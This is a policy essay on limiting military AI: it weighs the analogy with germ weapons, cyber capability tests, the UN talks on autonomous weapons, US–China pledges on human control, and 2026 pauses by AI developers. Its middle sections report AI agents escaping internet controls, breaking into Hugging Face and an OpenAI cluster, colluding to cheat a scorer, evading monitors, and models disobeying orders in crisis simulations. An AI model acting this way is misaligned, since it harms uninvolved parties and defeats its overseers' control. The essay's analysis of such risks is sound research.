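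Some contracts already limit how armed forces can use AI. OpenAI says its agreements with the Pentagon do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This also complicates the row on reputation. Building a powerful model brings prestige, but OpenAI probably thinks some military uses would damage its reputation.

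Dasdan makes germ weapons look easier to control than they were. He treats their facilities as visible, but the Soviet Union hid its programme for decades, and he cites a study that attributes the weakness of the 1972 convention to failures of verification. Civilian and military biology also share equipment and staff. Germ weapons were therefore much like AI, both in being hard to verify and in overlapping with civilian work. Governments still banned them, which was easier because few armies wanted them.

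The row on warning time compares different things. For chemical and nuclear weapons, Dasdan uses roughly the time governments took to agree on treaties, 1925 to 1993 and 1942 to 1968 respectively. For AI, he uses a forecast of how soon human-level systems might arrive. The world had little warning of nuclear weapons either, since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, three years after his starting date for them.

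He calls the barriers to entry low, although he puts the cost of developing a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can spend that much, but some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone with suitable computers can run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found in 2025 that these models trailed the best ones by six to ten months in cyber tests, and it later measured a smaller gap. It warned that open-weight models might take longer to match the most recent jumps in capability. Even so, a weak state can expect to have something close to last year's best model without building one.

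AI would pass the redundancy test outright if it really had no substitute, but people can do most of what current models do for armed forces, only more slowly. An American army team says that an agent it built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Without the agent, staff could still do the task in 85 more hours. Dasdan's entry is more convincing where time is short, as when armed forces must respond to a network attack within minutes, or where no staff could be large enough. It may also be right about the future systems he mainly has in mind, which might do things that no person can.

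Dasdan's claim that nobody can verify AI development holds for some agreements but not others. Training a frontier model requires a large cluster of specialised chips, and Dasdan concedes that such hardware is easier to detect than software. He expects this advantage to shrink as developers learn to train good models with fewer chips, and cites the efficiency of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Checking what a finished model can do is much harder. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with inspections under the INF Treaty, where inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement. No test of an AI system offers similar proof of what harm it might do, and research on the inner workings of models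 has not yet produced evidence that experts generally accept. For now, governments could probably verify a limit on the size of training runs, but not a limit on what models can do or what armies use them for.

### What armed forces want from AI

The most detailed public evidence comes from the United States. On 9 January 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda that set out an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The department's strategy memorandum predicted that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" (Department of War, 2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that the memorandum also covers using AI to plan campaigns and carry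 out strikes.

The department has since given its staff access to several commercial models. Vincent reported at the end of August that models from xAI and OpenAI had joined Google's on a shared portal (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). In November the department renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but said the office's mission had not changed (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026).

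KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had more than 300 AI projects under way by October 2026, citing a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO examined ten of them closely, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help commanders make tactical decisions. Not all of these use frontier models, and some are at an early stage.

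This evidence of usefulness is not circular, because it comes from what commanders requested and bought when no ban was in prospect. Only the Joint Chiefs defended germ weapons in 1969, but AI has the support of the Secretary of Defense, the research office, units in the field, and a large civilian industry that would keep developing it if the Pentagon lost interest.

Plans are evidence only of what officials expect. The performance figures come mostly from the teams that built the tools, and many of the gains are in office work. Those savings are real, but they do not show that AI wins battles. For example, the army team that shortened the cyber task also built an agent that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, and the army has a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about rules and waivers.

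Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as proof that competition overwhelms attempts at restraint. Both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, and Ukraine expected to make 4.5 million in 2025. But Russia and Ukraine had never agreed to limit drones, so neither broke a commitment by building more. Dasdan acknowledges that people still pilot most of these drones remotely. The war shows how quickly armies adopt a cheap weapon that works, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier AI.

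### Why the gains may come slowly

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies change military power differently from new weapons. Their main example is electricity, and they think AI will plausibly follow the same course. The effects are broad but slow, because armed forces have to reorganise before they can use the technology well, and much of the benefit comes indirectly through a more productive economy. Countries with a strong industrial base in the technology gain the most.

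The Pentagon's record gives this some support. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department historically used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, 2026). Since at least 2022 the department has been working on a system to link sensors and commanders across all the services, using AI to interpret the data. In 2025 the GAO was still recommending that the department find a way to guide its investments in the system and measure its progress (Fujimoto and Benz). The army team behind the faster cyber task sends people to live alongside units and relies on trained volunteers to spread each tool. Building such systems and spreading such tools takes time, however good the models are.

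If Ding and Dafoe are right, a country whose models were a year behind its rival's would lose little on the battlefield in that year, so a pause would do it less harm than Dasdan assumes. But by the same argument, a long halt would do more harm, because a country that held back its civilian AI industry for a decade would give up the base on which its future military strength depends. Their view therefore favours short or partial limits over a renunciation like Nixon's.

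### Measured cyber ability

Cyber operations may be an exception to this slow pattern, because a model that already works on computers needs little new equipment or reorganisation to be useful there. Governments have also published results from testing models' cyber abilities, whereas the American government kept its field trials of germ weapons secret.

AISI built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over from a starting point inside it. The task has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert 20 hours. No model had completed it until April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, had done so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

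According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview tested a month later took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are a small sample, so the newer version's improvement on the older one's three successes could be partly luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the older one had never done.

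The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete in 80% of attempts, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either trend predicted. The figures are rough, since the institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Mythos Preview also solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests can no longer show where its limits are.

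All these targets were easier than real ones. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker who fails four times in ten against a real opponent may lose the advantage of surprise or reveal its identity. The British government similarly warned in June, in *When AI leaves the lab*, that a high score in an artificial test does not guarantee good results in practice.

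An outside evaluator, Irregular, has since tested models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the models to find. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical for cyber ability. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and on assessments by experts, who watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a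 hardened operating system. The rating is less likely to be mere advertising because it obliged OpenAI to restrict access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and Irregular's results also support it.

AI does much better in cyber operations than germ weapons did in war on two of the four tests of 1969, speed and redundancy. It is fast because a model works around the clock and its owner can run many copies. It is partly redundant for the great powers, which already employ skilled hackers, but they could never employ as many hackers as they could run copies of a model. A weak state with few experts would gain more, because it would acquire an ability it lacked. Meselson's argument against pioneering a cheap weapon therefore partly applies to AI. However, the leading states have an advantage for some months before others catch up, and they can use the same models to find and repair flaws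 in their own systems.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

AI does worst on reliability and control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. Without anyone directing them to, the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

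OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and then gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. It says customer data and products were unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

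Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, supposedly working separately, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to the agents' behaviour, so they did not examine how well the safeguards worked or how far the damage went.

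Most often, the agents joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it. According to OpenAI, their efforts did not improve their scores. An army that had given such agents a military task would have found them spending days on a target nobody had chosen because of a mistaken belief.

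OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products, and the agents mainly responsible for the attack used a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That is some reassurance about ordinary users, but it is less relevant to armed forces, which might want a model without safeguards against attacking computer systems.

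AISI reported that during one of its own routine cyber tests, an agent took actions the institute had not approved. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute then worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the affected users. The versions AISI was testing were not on sale.

Researchers have also tested how models make decisions in simulated international crises. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five models played national leaders. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this. These were games with invented consequences, and the models are now old. But a commander would want strong evidence that newer models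 behave better before relying on their advice in a crisis.

Six of the ten Pentagon officials whom the GAO surveyed about their AI projects said that their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said that their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. By February 2026, the department had filled three of the ten authorised posts in the division that teaches those principles.

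### Is an uncontrollable system a poor weapon?

Nixon publicly objected to germ weapons because their effects might be uncontrollable, and the same objection may apply to AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, and then attacked their owner. In a war, agents like these might strike a neutral country or an ally, or hit a target their government had deliberately spared to avoid escalation. If armed forces came to see AI as too hard to control to be a useful weapon, however powerful it was, they might restrain it for the reason Nixon gave.

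This argument applies to some uses of AI much more than others. A tool that sorts intelligence reports or drafts orders for an officer to check can make mistakes, but it cannot attack anyone on its own. The danger comes mainly from agents that act for long periods with little supervision, particularly in computer networks. States might therefore limit such agents for fear of losing control, but keep using AI everywhere else.

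Control of AI may also improve with investment. The delay before germs make people ill is biological, and 27 years of American research did not remove it. No comparable obstacle to better control of AI is known, and developers have commercial reasons to pursue it, since few businesses will pay for an agent that breaks into other companies. Civilian spending is therefore, in effect, helping to make a military technology more dependable.

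The evidence on whether control is improving is mixed. After the July attack, OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's actions also raised about half as many serious warnings as Sol's in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, because its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. On 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software that others depend on. Both sets of findings may be right, because OpenAI and AISI tested different things and a model can improve in the situations its developer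 has thought of while getting worse in others.

States may also use a system they do not fully trust because they expect their rivals to use one. The Pentagon's January memorandum accepted this risk, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far a system does what its makers intend. American officials in 1969 did not feel this pressure over germ weapons.

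An example with invented figures shows how much depends on what each side expects. Suppose that deploying an unreliable AI system carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost a state 100, so the expected cost is 5. The system is worth 3 if the rival holds back and 8 if the rival deploys one too, because the state would otherwise be at a disadvantage. A state that puts the chance of its rival deploying at r can expect a benefit of

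3(1 − r) + 8r = 3 + 5r

This is more than 5 only if r is above 0.4, so a state will hold back if it is fairly confident that its rival will too, and otherwise deploy. Under these figures, two states could both hold back indefinitely if they could reassure each other, which makes verification valuable even though it is difficult. Dasdan, by contrast, assumes that a state does better by pressing ahead whatever its rival does.

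Better control would weaken this restraint. If engineers cut the chance of an accident to 2%, the expected loss would fall to 2, and the state would deploy the system whatever it expected its rival to do. Safer systems would do less harm each time they were used, but governments would have one less reason to agree not to use them. This problem did not arise with biological weapons, because nobody made them reliable enough to tempt the United States to take them up again.

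The figures include only the damage to the state that deploys the system. OpenAI's test in July also harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in it. A government that ignores harm to other countries will accept a less reliable system than it would if it suffered all the damage itself. It may also underestimate the risk to itself, as OpenAI did when it missed the warning signs.

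## Talks on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command

Armed forces trust AI with some tasks far more than with others, so governments may find it easier to limit particular uses than to limit the technology. Scharre and Lamberth draw a similar conclusion from the weapons of the industrial age. A promise in the 1890s to fight without industrial technology would have been hopeless, since nobody could have said whether a civilian railway might carry troops. A ban on all military AI looks impractical because "no AI" would be just as vague. Industrial-age governments did limit particular products of industry, however, and a few of those limits held. The rules on submarines and bombers were clear about which weapons they covered, but they failed because they did not suit the way the wars developed.

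Governments have spent the most time discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. They agreed more easily that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 ban on lasers that blind people permanently. States added the ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that wound too cruelly or harm civilians indiscriminately, before any army depended on such lasers. Many armies could build them today, and Scharre and Lamberth think they would undoubtedly be useful, but no army is known to have deployed them.

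The ban on blinding lasers takes little away from armies because it is narrow. Soldiers may still use dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily, and lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or damage an enemy's sensors. The rule depends on what a weapon is designed to do rather than on its power, so new technology has not made it obsolete. The CCW has no inspectors, but armies would gain so little by cheating that this ban hardly needs them.

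Crootof considers the laser ban a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Her eight factors for judging bans help explain why.

| Factor | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary suffering | Widely seen as causing it | Usually wound like other weapons |
| Inherently indiscriminate | No | Depends on the system and the setting |
| Proven usefulness | Little, since armies had not fielded them | Growing, as armies use them in war |
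| Only means to some end | No, because of dazzlers | Sometimes |
| Clear and narrow ban | Yes | Disputed |
| Earlier rules | Bans on other cruel weapons | None specific to them |
| Public pressure | Strong | Strong |
| States willing to join | Included the major powers | The United States, Russia and Israel resist |

The lack of lawful alternatives is probably the biggest obstacle. A remotely piloted drone can do the work of an autonomous one until the enemy jams its radio link. Warships have carried automatic guns for decades because sailors react too slowly to shoot down an incoming missile. In such cases, a military that gave up autonomy would have no other way to do the job.

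A narrower ban might avoid this difficulty. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and to restrict the rest. Armies should find it easier to give up the unpredictable weapons, which share the main fault that Nixon found in germ weapons. Giving up weapons that target people would be harder, because enemy soldiers are among the main targets of small drones.

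### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at informal CCW meetings in 2014. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and at the one in 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

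Two years later members told the experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Netherlands, as chair, revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported that position.

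The next review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, the United States had suggested that members spend five years on a non-binding text, while the Red Cross wanted a treaty within one year. The chair had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia was trying to stop the European Union from using the conference to denounce the war in Ukraine, so Russia's objections were not only about autonomous weapons.

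The countries at the UN talks agreed on a compromise after four in the morning on the last day. The experts have two years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thoeni, explains that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls the result a "significant achievement" and says that a binding treaty is still possible. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

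The compromise gives the experts a deadline and a more definite task, but the CCW still works by consensus, which has slowed the talks since 2014. Any of its 128 members can still block a treaty in 2028. Thoeni said that the experts would work out which weapons states could prohibit and which they could only regulate. The CCW's history suggests that the regulations would be the weaker part. Scharre and Lamberth call its rules on landmines and incendiary weapons, which allow the weapons but restrict how armies use them, "a miserable failure".

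Some observers and former officers want governments to consider leaving the UN framework, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s. Only 14 countries backed a complete ban at the CCW's first conference on mines in 1995, so supporters moved to a separate process led by Canada, and 122 countries signed a treaty clearly banning mines in 1997. Its members have since destroyed more than 53 million mines or removed them from their arsenals. But the United States, Russia and China never signed, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which all border Russia, have recently left because they again see a use for mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the countries that make them could have similar results. It might discourage other countries from acquiring the weapons, but it would not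 restrain the armies most likely to use them.

### Who wants a treaty, and why

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. Reuters reports that around 100 countries want binding rules soon, which suggests that many of the 163 are less committed than their votes imply.

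AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as the reluctant ones. The votes mostly support the view that governments resist limits on weapons they expect to benefit from. Most of the 163 supporting countries do not make advanced autonomous weapons and are more likely to face them than to use them, so they would give up little under a treaty. Their support resembles Britain's enthusiasm for banning germ weapons it did not have.

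Military advantage does not explain every position. Belarus probably followed Russia, its ally. France makes and exports advanced arms, yet in October it joined 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force "urgent", though that is not the same as supporting a treaty. China has a large drone industry and says it favours a binding treaty "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls this calculated ambiguity. The position earns China some goodwill from the majority without requiring it to give anything up.

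The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but has since opposed such resolutions. Its armed forces surely already valued autonomy in 2023, so a change of president probably mattered more than military usefulness. The early resolutions also demanded less, mainly reports and consultations.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots warns that autonomous weapons can spread quickly because they are relatively cheap to make. Meselson's case against cheap germ weapons would therefore apply to them too. The American government evidently does not find that argument decisive, probably because this time it would have to give up weapons it wants.

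### Declarations that nobody has to obey

The large powers have been more willing to sign statements with no legal force. In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and the United States and China both endorsed its call for responsible use. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

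The American government launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit, and more than 50 governments eventually endorsed it. They promised to follow the law of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. A careful army would do most of this for its own benefit, since commanders want to be able to stop their weapons. The declaration may still help by giving officers and lawyers a standard to cite when others want to cut corners. But it is weak evidence that governments will give up something useful, and China and Russia did not endorse it.

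### Why software is hard to check

Even governments that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons would have trouble checking that others obeyed it. A missile that chooses its own target can look exactly like one that a person guides, because the difference is in the software.

Inspectors could ask to examine the software, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that the owner could change it after they left. A country could send forbidden software to thousands of drones much faster than it could exceed a limit on missiles, which would require time and factories that satellites may see. Inspection could also expose weaknesses in the weapons, the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because an enemy who has read a drone's code may learn how to deceive it.

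Surprise visits would help little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country loads forbidden software on only five days a year, for exercises, and inspectors arrive unannounced on ten days chosen at random. The chance that at least one visit falls on one of those five days is about 13%. To raise it to two-thirds, roughly the chance of detection that a useful weapon required in the earlier example of two states, inspectors would have to come on more than 70 days a year. Even that many visits would fail against a country that tested the software in simulations and kept it off its weapons until a war began.

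Scharre and Lamberth consider several ways around the problem:

- Governments could limit what others can see. They might ban all small armed drones, for instance, whoever or whatever controls them. Cold War treaties did something similar by banning whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads. But a rule like this forbids much more than autonomy, and armies in Ukraine depend on small drones.
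- They could regulate behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to other ships. Each side could watch the other obey, though a software update could change the behaviour overnight.
- They could restrict advanced chips or large computing centres. This is more promising for the largest AI models than for weapons, since software that recognises a tank can run on a small chip inside a drone.
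- Engineers might find ways to monitor software continuously, build its limits into the hardware, or confirm how a program behaves without revealing its code. The first two would address changes made after an inspection, but these methods need further development.

The difficulty would continue in wartime. Investigators who recovered a drone might find that it could attack on its own, but they could not easily prove that it had done so. The accused government could claim that an operator had approved the strike. A country that suspected its enemy of cheating could not confirm it and would have a strong reason to remove the limits on its own weapons.

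### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so even though an adversary probably could not observe a breach, a problem Scharre and Lamberth had noted two years earlier for any limit on AI in nuclear command. The United States and China had no comparable agreement on autonomous weapons.

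The simplest explanation is that neither wanted to give up that control. A leader who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons hands over the most important decision he could make, and a single error could destroy his country. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in charge. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the later promise seemed to need no inspectors because there was so little temptation to cheat.

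A small temptation to automate nuclear launch remains, however. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order a reply, so they built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to the missile force if it detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had fallen silent. Its designers considered making it fully automatic, but the version that entered service left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker. A country with a smaller arsenal than its rival's, such as China, might also worry about losing the chance to retaliate. The Soviet choice suggests that even a government that fears a surprise attack prefers to leave the launch decision to people.

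China also took longer to agree than it should have if the pledge required no sacrifice. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same pledge, and China took six months to do so. But China broke off talks on nuclear arms control that July over American arms sales to Taiwan, so it may have been withholding the pledge until it had something to gain.

The Lima statement was also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American pledge of 2022 had covered actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out. The first version of the 2023 political declaration had similar wording about nuclear weapons, but the American government removed it from the final text that November. The Lima statement leaves both countries free to use AI to interpret radar signals, judge whether an attack is under way or recommend a response.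 These uses are attractive because a president might have only minutes to decide, but the short time also makes them dangerous, because a leader may simply accept a machine's confident warning. As with blinding lasers, the two governments gave up only the use they wanted least, keeping others they might need.

### A broader promise in Shenzhen

Two years later, Xi made a similar promise with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while the talks in Geneva were still going on. This one covered more than nuclear weapons. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). The Chinese version was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted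 the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

The American account comes from a television interview. Bessent also gave a narrower version of the promise, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", but he did not define a major action. It is also unclear how much a human would have to do, since an officer who approves a campaign in the morning is involved in it even if machines choose every target for the rest of the day.

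AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) notes that the United States and China are still competing for supremacy in AI. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent said that the United States had to stay ahead in AI, and that requiring a human in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, this promise, like the one in Lima, was easy to make because neither government expected to gain from breaking it.

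That may not last if machines begin to make decisions much faster than people can check them, because an army that waited for human approval would lose time without knowing whether its enemy was waiting too. The United States is also preparing to use more autonomy. In September its Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed either.

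## Attempts to slow or limit frontier AI

In Lima and Shenzhen, political leaders made promises about how armed forces use AI. During 2026 the leading developers also held back the technology itself for short periods. At the end of 2025 Dasdan wrote that "voluntary pauses fail to materialize", which is no longer literally true. How much the pauses show depends on what the developers gave up, whether the pauses depended on rivals also holding back, and whether outsiders could check them.

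### Pauses and delays in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its most advanced models from doing any research work that let them run code or reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

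In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of its own agents try to escape their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

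Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its models in the summer, after some of them breached real organisations during badly configured tests. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay that no incident had prompted. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data.

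| Company | What it held back | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
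| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This use of computing power will continue long after the pauses. On 30 November the company said its September pause had done real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

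Anthropic's sacrifice is easier to estimate. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and roughly a tenth to a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over China. The pause probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because it continued its smaller research projects. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

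The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of the delay, pointing out that Anthropic released new models in September and on 9 November. The company gave up some future ability but none of its current sales. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, but a major stock index added them the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, suggests in UA.News' Chinese edition that a slower pace may even suit the companies. He argues that each generation of models costs far more than the one before, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the race slows. If he is right, restraint cost the companies little for a reason unrelated to low usefulness.

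The companies also had selfish reasons to hold back. OpenAI's agents had taken over one of its own research clusters, so training more capable agents before fixing the safeguards would have put the company at risk. Anthropic wanted time mainly to improve its model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival that stole them would get the model without paying to train it, so even a company that cared only about its lead might delay training until it could secure the weights. These motives make the pauses weaker evidence that a developer will give up something it could safely use, though they do not make the pauses insincere.

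### Whether rivals had to pause too

Anthropic once promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tech Trenches describes a later pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it because at least one rival never would.

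Neither the November delay nor OpenAI's pauses had such a condition. But each was short enough for the company to expect to catch up, so they do not show what either company would do if a pause threatened its position. Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. UA.News quotes him as saying that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to write the rules into law.

A court might also treat an agreement among competing AI companies to slow down as illegal collusion. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Governments that agree on arms control face no such legal obstacle.

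### Who could check

The blog Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. There is some indirect evidence that the delay is real. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. The blogger accepts that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties. But Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin.

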